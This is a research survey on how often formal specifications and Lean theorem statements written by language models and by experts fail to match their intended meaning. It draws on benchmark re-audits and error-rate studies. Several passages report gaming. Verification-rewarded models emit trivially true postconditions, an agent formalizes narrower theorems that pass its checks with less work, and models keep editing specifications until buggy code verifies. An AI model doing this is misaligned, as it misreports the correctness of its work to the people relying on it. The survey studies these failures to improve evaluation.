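The symbol `==>` means "implies". If the output is −1, the target k must not be at any position. Otherwise the output must be a position in the list, and the target must be there. Every correct answer meets these conditions, but so does position 3 in the example. To reject it, the second branch also has to require that no earlier position holds the target:

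```
forall |i| 0 <= i < pos ==> arr[i] != k
```

People usually have examples of correct behaviour, such as the samples printed with a contest problem. These can't expose a postcondition that is too weak, since one that accepts everything would pass them all. Agarwal and colleagues showed the model three samples, all of which a correct specification should accept. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 77% to 58% when the evaluator added examples that a specification should reject.

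Good examples of wrong behaviour are harder to get. Agarwal and colleagues take many of theirs from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. If the website rejects a hack as invalid, they add it to their invalid inputs. If the hack is valid, they record what the attacked program returned and whether the website judged that output correct. This yields an average of 55 wrong outputs per problem, many from real programmers' mistakes. Xie and colleagues make wrong outputs for VeriContest by introducing bugs into correct programs and by altering correct answers.

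### An answer of [−9, −8] and an order of burgers

Testing altered answers exposed an error in VeriContest's specification for LeetCode 34, a problem from a programming practice website. The program must return the first and last positions of a target in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. For the list 5, 7, 7, 9 and the target 7, the right answer is [1, 2]. The original specification also accepted wrong outputs such as [−9, −8].

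The postcondition had clauses for the two outcomes a reader expects. Some required both results to be −1 if the target is absent, and the target to be absent if the first result is −1. Others evidently described real positions, which start at 0. None of them excluded −9, which is neither −1 nor a position. The correction requires each result to be −1 or at least 0. Without it, a program could check whether the target is in the list, return [−9, −8] if it is, and pass verification without finding any positions.

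The error in LeetCode 1276 involves a single symbol. A jumbo burger needs four tomato slices and one cheese slice, and a small burger needs two tomato slices and one cheese slice. Given t tomato slices and c cheese slices, the program must return how many burgers of each kind use up everything, or an empty list if that is impossible. With 16 tomato slices and 7 cheese slices, the answer is one jumbo and six small. A solution exists exactly when t is even and lies between 2c and 4c. The original specification included this clause:

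```
result.len() == 2 ==>
    t % 2 == 0 && 2 * c <= t && t <= 4 * c
```

The clause requires a solution to exist whenever the program returns two numbers. When the program returns an empty list, the left side is false, so the implication holds whatever t and c are. So a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. Xie and colleagues report that the two expert reviewers disagreed about this case at first. They then replaced `==>` with `<==>`, "if and only if", so that the program must also return two numbers whenever a solution exists.

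Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found the same mistake in Dafny. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that returns the elements two arrays share. It required the result to contain no repeats, and it also required this:

```
forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
```

One Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements shared by two arrays doesn't require the result to include all of them. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the program should return 4 and 5, but the specification also accepts 4 alone, 5 alone or an empty result. People who had reviewed it by hand gave it their top label, which is for specifications that fully capture the task. Lahiri found the gap by making small changes to the correct output and using Dafny to check whether the specification still held.

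Another specification in the same collection was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required the result to be at least as large as every difference, but it didn't require the result to equal one of them. A program could therefore return a million for a list of small numbers and still satisfy the specification.

### Conditions that models leave out

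The specifications that models wrote for Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark have similar gaps. One problem is to split the whole numbers from l to r into pairs that have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. That condition is necessary, and probably the first that comes to mind, but it isn't enough. For the numbers 3 to 6, the specification accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

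In another problem, the program must choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle with the smallest value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function, `score_leq`, to compare this value for two rectangles, but the postcondition never calls it. The specification therefore accepts any rectangle that the sticks can form. For example, it accepts a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, although the list has enough sticks of length 1 to make a square with a value of 16. A reviewer who sees a correct comparison function may assume that the postcondition uses it, much as a reader of the Lean statement about logarithms may assume that the statement uses the loop γ.

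Kimi K2.6's postcondition for the same problem left out more, requiring only two pairs of equal numbers. For sticks of lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, it accepted the output 12, 12, 1, 1, even though no stick had length 12.

Preconditions can also omit requirements. In one problem, the program receives n rectangles, some n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and must find such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both copied the limits on the coordinates but omitted this guarantee. Their preconditions therefore accept three rectangles with gaps between them, where no point lies in two rectangles. No program can return a right answer for that input, so even a correct program would fail to verify against a faithful postcondition.

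A specification can also be too strong because it contains a bug. For a problem about counting the whole-number points covered by a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition recalculates the answer by cutting the circles into horizontal intervals, sorting and merging them, and adding up their lengths. The calculation contains a mistake, so for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1, the postcondition rejects the correct answer, 13. Claude Opus 4.6 used a simpler rule, which takes the tallest circle covering each horizontal position and counts the points in that column. Its specification passed every test. A postcondition that reads like a program needs as much checking as a program, which defeats much of the purpose of writing one.

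### Why a successful proof gives no warning

A verifier checks that a program's output satisfies the postcondition for every allowed input, but not whether other outputs would satisfy it too. Removing a condition from the postcondition leaves less to prove, so a program that meets a strong postcondition also meets every weaker version of it. In the extreme case, any output satisfies Dafny's `ensures true`. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a binary search whose postcondition requires only that the result be a valid index or −1. A correct search satisfies this postcondition, but so does a program that always returns −1.

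Rewarding a model when its output verifies therefore encourages weak specifications. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to add specifications to finished Dafny programs. When training rewarded outputs for compiling and verifying, Dafny verified 85% of the outputs from a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 31% had specifications at least as strong as the reference. For a program that sets up a board with nine cells, one trained model's postconditions included `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`, which are true but unrelated to the board.

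Yan and colleagues then added a reward for strength. To earn it, a specification had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and its postcondition had to imply the reference's. The share of outputs that Dafny verified fell to 75%, but the share at least as strong as the reference rose to 45%.

Their analysis of 115 failed outputs from the 3-billion-parameter model, after training that included the reward for strength, found three kinds of failure:

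| Kind of failure | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | The program often verified, but the specification failed the comparison with the reference |
| Unverifiable | 51 | Dafny could not complete the proof |
| Trivial | 4 | The postcondition was `true` or compared something with itself |

Anyone who runs Dafny will notice the 51 unverifiable outputs, but not the weak and trivial specifications that verify. Some of the unverifiable outputs may have the right postcondition. One has a postcondition that correctly requires the program to return true exactly when a list has no repeats. Its proof failed because the model had not supplied a suitable loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop and that Dafny needs for its proof.

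The figure of 60 depends on the references, which Claude wrote and no person corrected one by one. Yan and colleagues give an example of a weak specification for a program that processes weather data. The model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0. The reference requires every value to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes no sense as a limit on humidity. The model's precondition fails the comparison because it excludes inputs that the reference allows, such as a humidity of −5, but it is more sensible on this point. The 60 also include cases in which the comparison failed to parse. The analysis is good evidence that weak specifications are much more common than trivial ones among this model's failures, but the exact split is less reliable.

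The models in this experiment were also given the finished program, so they were describing code rather than translating a request. If the code had a bug, an exact description of the code would include the bug.

### An array that can change length

Zeng and colleagues look for weak postconditions by also using Dafny to try to prove that any value satisfying the postcondition equals the program's output. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the program returns 5, but 3 and 100 also satisfy the postcondition. The proof therefore fails, which shows that the postcondition is too weak.

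With this check they found a weak specification in a set of 50 that experts had written. Sample 625 leaves out the condition that the array keeps its length. To see why this could matter, suppose a program should return a new array with the first and last elements exchanged. A specification might require three things:

- The first element of the result is the last element of the input.
- The last element of the result is the first element of the input.
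- Every element between them is the same as the input's element at that position.

For the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 4, 2, 3, 1. But the result 4, 1 also meets all three conditions, because it has nothing between its ends. In English, "exchange the first and last elements" implies that the other elements stay. Leaving out the length condition would be harmless in a program that changes an existing array, because a Dafny array's length can't change once it is created. A reviewer has to know this rule to decide whether the omission is an error.

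The reverse proof compares the specification with the program, so it doesn't catch a bug that appears in both. It also requires a single output for each input, so it rejects the many faithful specifications that allow several. For example, any valid set of pairs is a correct answer to the problem about pairs without common factors, so a faithful specification would accept them all and fail the check.

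### Why postconditions are harder to judge by reading

Xie and colleagues consider preconditions easy to validate by reading, because most are simple limits on the input, such as the length of a list or the range of its values. They use their tests with wrong outputs on postconditions, which have to describe the whole relation between input and output. A reviewer can usually check a precondition against the problem's list of input limits. The promise about the rectangles was an exception, because the problem states it in the opening paragraph, away from the list of limits that both models copied correctly.

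Checking a postcondition line by line is less useful, because every line of a weak postcondition can be true of a correct answer. The shared elements are in both arrays, the paired numbers aren't both even, and two burger counts do mean that a solution exists. A reviewer who asks only whether each line is right will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer has to think of a wrong answer and check whether any line rejects it. There are far more wrong answers than right ones, and nobody would think to try some of them, such as [−9, −8].

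Implications add to the difficulty. English speakers often say "if" when they mean "if and only if", so a reader may read an implication as if it held in both directions without noticing. The reader also has to remember that an implication requires nothing when its left side is false.

### What examples can do for programs but not for theorems

A specification that is too weak always accepts some wrong output or leaves out some valid input, though testers may not find this counterexample. A misformalized theorem need not have a counterexample, as the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers showed. Most theorem statements also can't be run on examples. A statement about all continuous functions has no inputs and outputs to try, and no computer can check every case.

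Some program specifications can't be run either. Agarwal and colleagues' evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects an example. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator converts the specification into ordinary Rust code, with a loop in place of each "for all". This works when the loop has a fixed range, such as the positions in a list, but not for a condition on every possible list. Xie and colleagues' conversion tool could not handle 152 of VeriContest's 1,006 postconditions, and it failed on 18% of hard LeetCode problems and 5% of easy ones. Reviewers are therefore more likely to have to rely on reading alone on hard problems.

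Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen examples per set are usually enough to catch a specification that fails their full suite, though they note that no finite set can rule out every error.

Someone also has to know the right answers. Contest websites have programs that decide whether an input is valid and an output correct, but most software has no such programs, and people make mistakes when they write examples by hand. In the Dafny collection that Lahiri tested, a correct specification for cubing a number failed because someone had entered the cube of 5 as 25.

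## How often do models write statements that compile but mean something else?

Reviewers usually see only the statements that compile, since the software has already rejected the others. The error rate they face is therefore the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful. Papers more often report how many tasks a model gets right, which doesn't distinguish unfaithful statements from ones that don't compile. Several recent studies give enough detail to separate the two. In those studies, the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful ranges from at least about 1% for the newest models tested to more than half for some others.

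### Textbook theorems in Lean

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean, and a statement can have several faithful translations, so the researchers had no answer key. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

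A GPT-5.2 agent with tools for working in Lean produced translations that compiled for 198 of 227 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Three people read the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. By majority vote, they found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful.

At least 27% of the agent's compiling statements were wrong. An expert who read 70 of the accepted statements rejected 3 of them. At that rate, about 6 of the 131 accepted statements would be wrong, bringing the total to roughly 60 of 198, or about 30%.

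The other seven systems had one attempt at each statement and no tools. Some are general models, and others are smaller models trained to translate mathematics into Lean or to prove Lean theorems.

| System | Type | Compiled but not accepted (% of all statements) | Real errors (% of all statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | General, with tools | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | Translator | 21.2 | 20.3 |
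| Goedel-Prover | Prover | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | Translator | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | Prover | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | Translator | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 1.3 | 0.4 |

People labelled the agent's errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the other rejected translations, after a trial on cases people had already labelled.

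A system can have a small gap because little of its output compiles, so the agent's gap, the largest in the table, doesn't show that it is the worst system. Goedel-Prover's gap is half the agent's, but the judges accepted at most 6.2% of its translations, so more than two thirds of those that compiled were wrong. Many errors by the systems without tools were also obvious, such as a tautology or the word `True` in place of the claim. A reviewer would spot these much faster than a misleading library definition.

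### Why repairing a statement can change its meaning

Zhang and colleagues also tested which tools produced the agent's gap. One tool gets a first draft from Herald, another looks up definitions in Mathlib and searches the web, and a third compiles the current statement and returns Lean's error messages. The researchers ran the agent on all 227 statements with each of the eight combinations of tools. They measured each tool's effect as the average change from adding it to each of the four combinations of the other two.

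Compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points. The share that compiled and that the judges accepted as faithful rose by 27.2 points, while the share that compiled but that they rejected as unfaithful rose by 22.1. Search raised the share that compiled by 9.7 points, and the judges accepted nearly all of that gain as faithful. Drafts from Herald made little difference.

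| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejected share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 | 17% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 | 27% |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 37% |
| Feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 | 30% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 | 34% |

Feedback is clearly worth having, because on its own it nearly tripled the number of accepted statements. But most of GPT-5.2's translations failed to compile without it, so nobody would have had to read them to reject them. Feedback turned many of those failures into statements that compile but are wrong.

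A Lean error message might show that a name doesn't exist or that two types don't match, but it doesn't show which correction keeps the intended meaning. In one logged run, the agent needed to express that a polynomial is not constant. It looked up two possible names for the property, then correctly wrote that the polynomial's degree is not 0. The condition that the polynomial is not 0 would also have compiled, but it would make a theorem such as "every non-constant complex polynomial has a root" false, because the constant polynomial 1 is not 0 and has no root.

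The agent's stopping rule made such errors more likely to remain in the final statement. A run ended as soon as the statement compiled in Lean. The prompt included an instruction to check faithfulness before finishing, but the software did not enforce it.

In the runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of results after one or two repair steps and 11.5% after 19 to 24. Part of the difference arises because hard statements need more steps, but a long repair is still a useful warning sign. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the errors. For 34 statements, the agent with all three tools produced a compiling translation that the judges rejected, although the same model with fewer tools had produced one that they accepted.

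Search seems to help because the model can look up a definition instead of guessing until something compiles. When the agent already had feedback, adding search cut its calls to the compiler by about 30% and the gap by 8.1 points. The gap also varied by model. With all three tools, it was 26.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each had one attempt and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's 96.0%, both higher rates than the GPT-5.2 agent achieved with compiler feedback. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this test, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model, compared with 20.7% from GPT-5.2 itself without tools.

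The judge rejected 25 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and found only one real error in GPT-6 Astra's translations and three in Claude Opus 5.5's. They attributed the other 50 rejections to the judge's mistakes, to defects in the textbook statements, or to both. Part of this finding has independent support from Lean, which proved the two versions equivalent in nine pairs of translations to which GPT-5.2 had given different grades.

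The four errors amount to 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These are minimum rates, because nobody reviewed the 189 translations from each model that the judge accepted. Those translations may contain few errors, since GPT-5.2 rarely accepted a wrong statement from the older agent. But a better model's remaining errors could be subtler, and the judge could miss them more often.

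The results are good evidence that newer models make far fewer errors on standard university material, but they don't establish an error rate of 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and both models may have seen the public textbooks in training. The statements also included nothing from current research.

### When the model must also prove the theorem

In larger projects, a model usually has to prove its statements as well as write them. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, built to formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject Mathlib covers almost none of. The paper reports that the resulting Lean project had no unfinished proofs and no added axioms.

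They then used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to compare 95 of the Lean statements with the book. It marked 40 of them (42%) as not implying what the book says. Two of the authors regraded a sample of 20, and agreed with the model on all ten statements it had accepted and eight of the ten it had rejected. If the same proportions held for all 95 statements, about a third would be wrong, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

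One theorem in the book concerns n × n matrices of any size. The Lean project instead has seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. Another Lean theorem assumes a bound on a matrix that the book doesn't require. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the Lean version introduces only one.

All these changes reduce the work, which may be why they occurred. The pipeline automatically blocked edits that didn't compile or that increased the number of unfinished proofs, but not statements that covered less than the book.

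Meek and colleagues applied the same audit to two projects by other teams. The judge found that 18% of 1,438 statements in RepoProver's formalization of a combinatorics textbook diverged from their source, as did 25% of 1,864 statements in a project called M2F. The M2F figure is weaker evidence about faithfulness because nearly all the comparisons used M2F's own descriptions of its theorems instead of the original textbook. Meek and colleagues suggest that their agent did worse than RepoProver because Mathlib covers the subject their agent worked on so poorly. That is plausible, but differences between the agents could also explain the result.

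These percentages depend heavily on who grades the statements. Ospanov and colleagues gave Herald up to 128 attempts at each problem in the miniF2F test set. An automated judge put its accuracy at 97.5%, but human reviewers put it at 62.7%.

Human labels also give some idea of which errors are typical. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh took a random sample of 400 outputs from one translation system. Of the errors people labelled, 94% fell into four classes, which include swapped quantifiers and dropped hypotheses. A random sample is a better guide to the usual mix of errors than a collection of striking examples.

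### Scores on program specifications

Researchers can test a program's specification on examples, so they depend less on anyone's reading of it. Agarwal and colleagues gave each model Verus, a command line and documentation, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, writing specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the 581 problems. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

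Some of the failures never compiled. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 191 specifications that compiled but were wrong, and about 336 that passed. So at least 36% of its compiling specifications were wrong, a higher share than for the Lean agent.

VeriContest is a harder test of writing Verus correctly because Xie and colleagues gave each model one worked example and one attempt, and didn't let it run the verifier. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct specification for 57.16% of the 1,006 problems and correct code for 97.51%.

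It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.5 misunderstood 43% of the problems. Syntax errors account for 72.3% of its failed specifications. Leaving those out gives the error rate among specifications that a reviewer might see:

| Model | Correct code | Correct specification | Wrong share of specifications without syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 58% |
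| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 7.9% | 84% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on Verus-SpecBench, scored only 22.56% on VeriContest's specifications. The benchmarks use different problems and tests, but much of the difference in scores probably comes from the tools, because a model that can run Verus has a chance to fix its syntax.

### Why correct code does not imply a correct specification

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. When they asked the same model for a Python program instead, it solved 153 of the problems (82%), so it evidently understood most of them well enough to solve them.

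A specification has to state some things that a program can assume, such as that the list given to a binary search is sorted. A bug in a program tends to produce a wrong output in some test, but leaving a condition out of the specification doesn't change what the program does.

Xie and colleagues give a clear example from LeetCode 34, the search for a target's first and last positions. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the specification, the code and the proof together. Its code was a correct binary search that passed every test, and Verus verified it. But this was the whole postcondition:

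```
result.len() == 2
```

Verus had proved only that the program returns two numbers. The precondition was wrong as well, because it didn't require the list to be sorted.

GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for this problem, which required the input to be sorted and the results to point to the target. Verus rejected its program because the proof was incomplete. Someone who judged only by the verifier's result would have preferred the other specification, which required almost nothing.

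### When the code has a bug

In practice, models often write specifications for existing code that may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 with bugs. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro the problem description and the code, without any hint about whether the code was correct. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a language for describing C programs, and the tool Frama-C checked them. All three models ran with thinking mode off, so they may do better in normal use.

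A faithful specification should make verification fail when the code has a bug. But a failed verification doesn't prove that the specification is faithful, so Wang and colleagues also ran each specification on up to 40 test cases. By this measure, each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the buggy programs. The true figure for GPT-5.5 could be much higher, because the method couldn't classify 303 of its 727 specifications that compiled.

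In the worst outcome, the buggy program passes verification. This happened 33 times with GPT-5.5, 69 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 83 times with GPT-5.4 mini. Some of these specifications were too weak. For each model, more than half of these specifications followed the code's wrong behaviour instead of the problem description.

One of the correct programs shows why postconditions copied from the code pass verification so easily. The task is to count the cells in a figure that starts as one cell and, at each step, gains every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the problem description as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the description does. Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula, so verification failed.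 A copied formula would have passed just as easily if the formula in the program had been wrong.

Repair can also make a specification less faithful. Wang and colleagues tried a workflow in which models revised their specifications in response to Frama-C's messages, while a model judge decided when to stop. For correct programs, the number of verified specifications across the three models rose from 248 to 364 after revision. For buggy programs, the number of faithful specifications rose from 680 to 799 overall, but GPT-5.5's fell slightly, from 256 to 251. Its results peaked after the first round of revision. A proof should fail when the program is buggy, so a model that keeps editing the specification until the proof succeeds has to remove the condition that exposed the bug.

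## How many errors do expert reviewers leave behind?

Researchers can count the errors a reviewer missed only by having the work checked again, so most of the evidence on expert review comes from re-audits by people, models or automated tests.

### What a re-audit can measure

Suppose reviewers catch 30 errors in a set of statements, and a re-audit later finds 20 more. The reviewers caught 30 of the 50 known errors, or 60%. But the re-audit may have missed some too. If it missed ten, the reviewers caught 30 of 60, or 50%. A re-audit can therefore give only an upper limit on the first reviewers' detection rate.

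Calculating even the upper limit requires knowing how many errors the first reviewers caught, and few projects publish that number. Most teams correct mistakes as they go and release only the finished collection. A re-audit can then show that at least a certain share of the approved statements are wrong, but not what share of the errors the reviewers caught. If 20% of the statements in a collection are wrong, the reviewers may have been careless, or they may have been good reviewers checking the work of writers who made a great many mistakes.

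The method of the re-audit matters as well. A search for counterexamples, for instance, finds only false statements.

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes AnnalsChallenge, a collection of Lean statements, without proofs, of the main results of 50 recent papers in a top mathematics journal. The team wrote all the statements by hand over ten months. They began with the papers whose results looked easiest to state, and for 36 of the 50 they expected Mathlib to have every definition they needed.

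The reviewers then checked each statement in more depth than most statements will get in ordinary use, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, differences from the paper and misreadings of it. The team included mathematicians from a range of fields who had used Lean before, and it asked a paper's authors when the meaning was unclear.

After the human review, the team ran three AI audits on each file, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statement and the definitions it relies on, and suggested testing special cases. The team checked the models' findings by hand and concluded that their own Lean statement had been wrong for 11 of the 50 papers. So at least 22% of these statements still contained a mistake after experts had written and reviewed them.

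For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one of these theorems, a certain positive quantity is at most a multiple of log ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2. Specialists would supply that assumption automatically, which is probably why nobody had noticed the gap. Whether to count these seven depends on whether a faithful statement has to match the paper's text or its intended meaning, since a Lean version that leaves out the same assumption matches only the text. If they count, the share with a problem rises to 36%.

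Browning and colleagues don't report how many errors their own review caught, so nobody can calculate its detection rate. They also combine the results of the three audits, so readers can't tell whether the last one still found new errors. Knowing that would give some idea of how many are left.

The team corrected the statements before release and knows of no errors found since. By 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50. A proof shows that a statement isn't false, but the statement could still be too weak.

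### Formal Conjectures

A much larger collection of research mathematics, Formal Conjectures, has had many more corrections. Google DeepMind hosts it, and anyone can contribute. Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October 2026 it had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalizations. The project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), reports 7,559 statements and 291 fixed misformalizations. The larger total includes 2,752 small test and library statements, which account for only part of the difference between the two totals. Neither paper explains why the numbers of fixes differ.

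Dividing fixes by statements gives 14% with one pair of figures and 4% with the other. Neither is an error rate, because a single statement may need several fixes and a statement that nobody has rechecked counts as correct.

Experts had reviewed these statements before anyone found the errors. The project requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. Before the first release in May 2025, core Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts also audited the general setup and the first set of problems. Contributors wrote the early statements entirely by hand, but most of the recent submissions involve AI tools. Firsching and colleagues don't say how many of the errors came from each type of submission.

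They sort the 291 errors by cause. In 252 of them (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, and only the translation was at fault. A reviewer who knew Lean well could have found these errors by carefully comparing the two versions. The largest group, with 140 errors, is plain misrepresentations, such as a dropped hypothesis or the wrong quantifier. Another 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean treats a type or an operation.

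One error of this last kind was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But in Lean, every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

A later audit gives a better idea of how many errors remain. Firsching and colleagues rechecked a fixed set of 100 statements from an early release, using the project's later fixes and human and model checks. They found 14 unfaithful statements and call this a lower bound. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak.

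The set contained no open conjectures, although the collection exists mainly for them. It also included 43 test and library statements, which tend to be simple. The error rate among the open conjectures could well be higher, since nobody has a proof to test them against. The project regularly runs automated provers on them, and when people inspect a proof or disproof that a prover has found, they usually discover a misformalization.

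### Errors that stayed in public benchmarks for years

Two older benchmarks, ProofNet and miniF2F, had even more errors. The re-audits don't describe how the statements were reviewed before publication, so the results are better evidence about published statements than about reviewers. But many teams had used both benchmarks, and every team had a reason to want the statements right.

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 undergraduate exercises, or 31.8%. The paper used two conversions of the benchmark from an older version of Lean. The conversions had changed little, so most of the mistakes probably came from the originals. People must have written nearly all of the originals, because the best model in the original ProofNet study translated only about 16% of the exercises correctly.

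Poiroux and colleagues went through the benchmark three times, each time reading every statement, running an automated prover, and searching for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. When the prover succeeded, they read its proof to see whether it exploited a flaw they had missed. At least one error still seems to have survived. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran their automatic checkers on the corrected benchmark and found a counterexample to one of its statements.

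In miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 statements that nobody could prove, 88 that were simpler than the original problem and 81 that were much simpler. If these groups don't overlap, they total 185 of the 488 statements, or 38%. The benchmark dates from 2021, before language models could translate mathematics reliably, so humans again wrote most of the statements. Some of the simplifications are mild, so not everyone would call all 185 statements wrong.

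One of the 16 is about cube roots. The problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. The Lean version copies both formulas and lets r be any real number. Students learn that the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers to fit with complex numbers, which makes (−8)^(1/3) equal to 1. As a result, the first equation also holds when r is about −143.6. In that case r³ is negative, so the second equation is false. Because the Lean statement looks exactly like the problem, a reader would have to know Mathlib's definition of powers to suspect an error.

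Errors like this can last for years because a prover's failure on a false statement looks the same as its failure on a hard one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with proven faults from four datasets, and neither prover solved any. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Both still failed on most of them, so failure alone would not have shown which statements were false.

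People are even less likely to notice oversimplified statements, because a prover that solves one appears to be doing well. The prover Goedel-V2 solved 42 of the 45 greatly simplified problems in miniF2F's test set, but 36 after Ospanov and colleagues restored the missing content.

### Why 4,833 warnings are not 4,833 errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks, including ProofNet and miniF2F, and got 4,833 findings, the largest number in this literature. They rightly warn against treating this count as an error rate.

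The checkers covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F. A fault copied from one version to the next counted each time. Most findings are also only warnings. For example, a checker reports a division whenever it can't confirm that the denominator is non-zero, even if the rest of the problem shows that it is. On ProverBench, a language model classified 150 of 427 warnings as harmless, and none of the 150 was a confirmed error.

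The checkers produced a machine-verifiable certificate for 398 of the findings. Half of these, 199, come from a single flaw in how ProverBench was built, which left axioms in the problem files. These axioms are a loophole in the evaluation rather than a mistranslation. The certified findings also include 79 counterexamples, some of them counted more than once.

There may be more errors than the 398 certified findings, because these checkers miss dropped parts and true statements with the wrong meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also don't separate statements that people wrote from those that models wrote, so their totals can't be used to compare the two.

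### What seven minutes of expert review caught

Unlike the mathematical collections, VeriContest reports how many errors the first reviewers caught. A model also wrote most of its specifications. The order of the stages determines which errors each group had a chance to find.

Four experts wrote the first 91 specifications and cross-checked each other's work. A coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the other 915, along with programs and proofs. The programs had to pass the contest website's tests, and Verus had to prove that each one met its specification. These checks should have removed most specifications that were too strong, so the errors left for the reviewers would mostly have been specifications that were too weak.

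At least two of six experts then independently reviewed each of the agent's problems, and a third reviewer compared their verdicts. The review took about seven minutes per problem on average, during which the experts had to consider the program and the proof as well as the specification. Xie and colleagues report that this review and the later checks found 132 specifications that needed correction.

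| Check | Wrong specifications found |
|---|---|
| First expert review of the agent's work | 45 |
| Running postconditions on wrong outputs | 60 |
| Expert review of postconditions that software could not run | 13 |
| Expert review of preconditions | 14 |

The reviewers caught 45 of 105 errors (43%) if only the first two rows count, and 45 of 132 (34%) if all four do. The 34% figure is valid only if the review of preconditions came after the first expert review, and Xie and colleagues don't say when it took place. Leaving out that review gives 38%.

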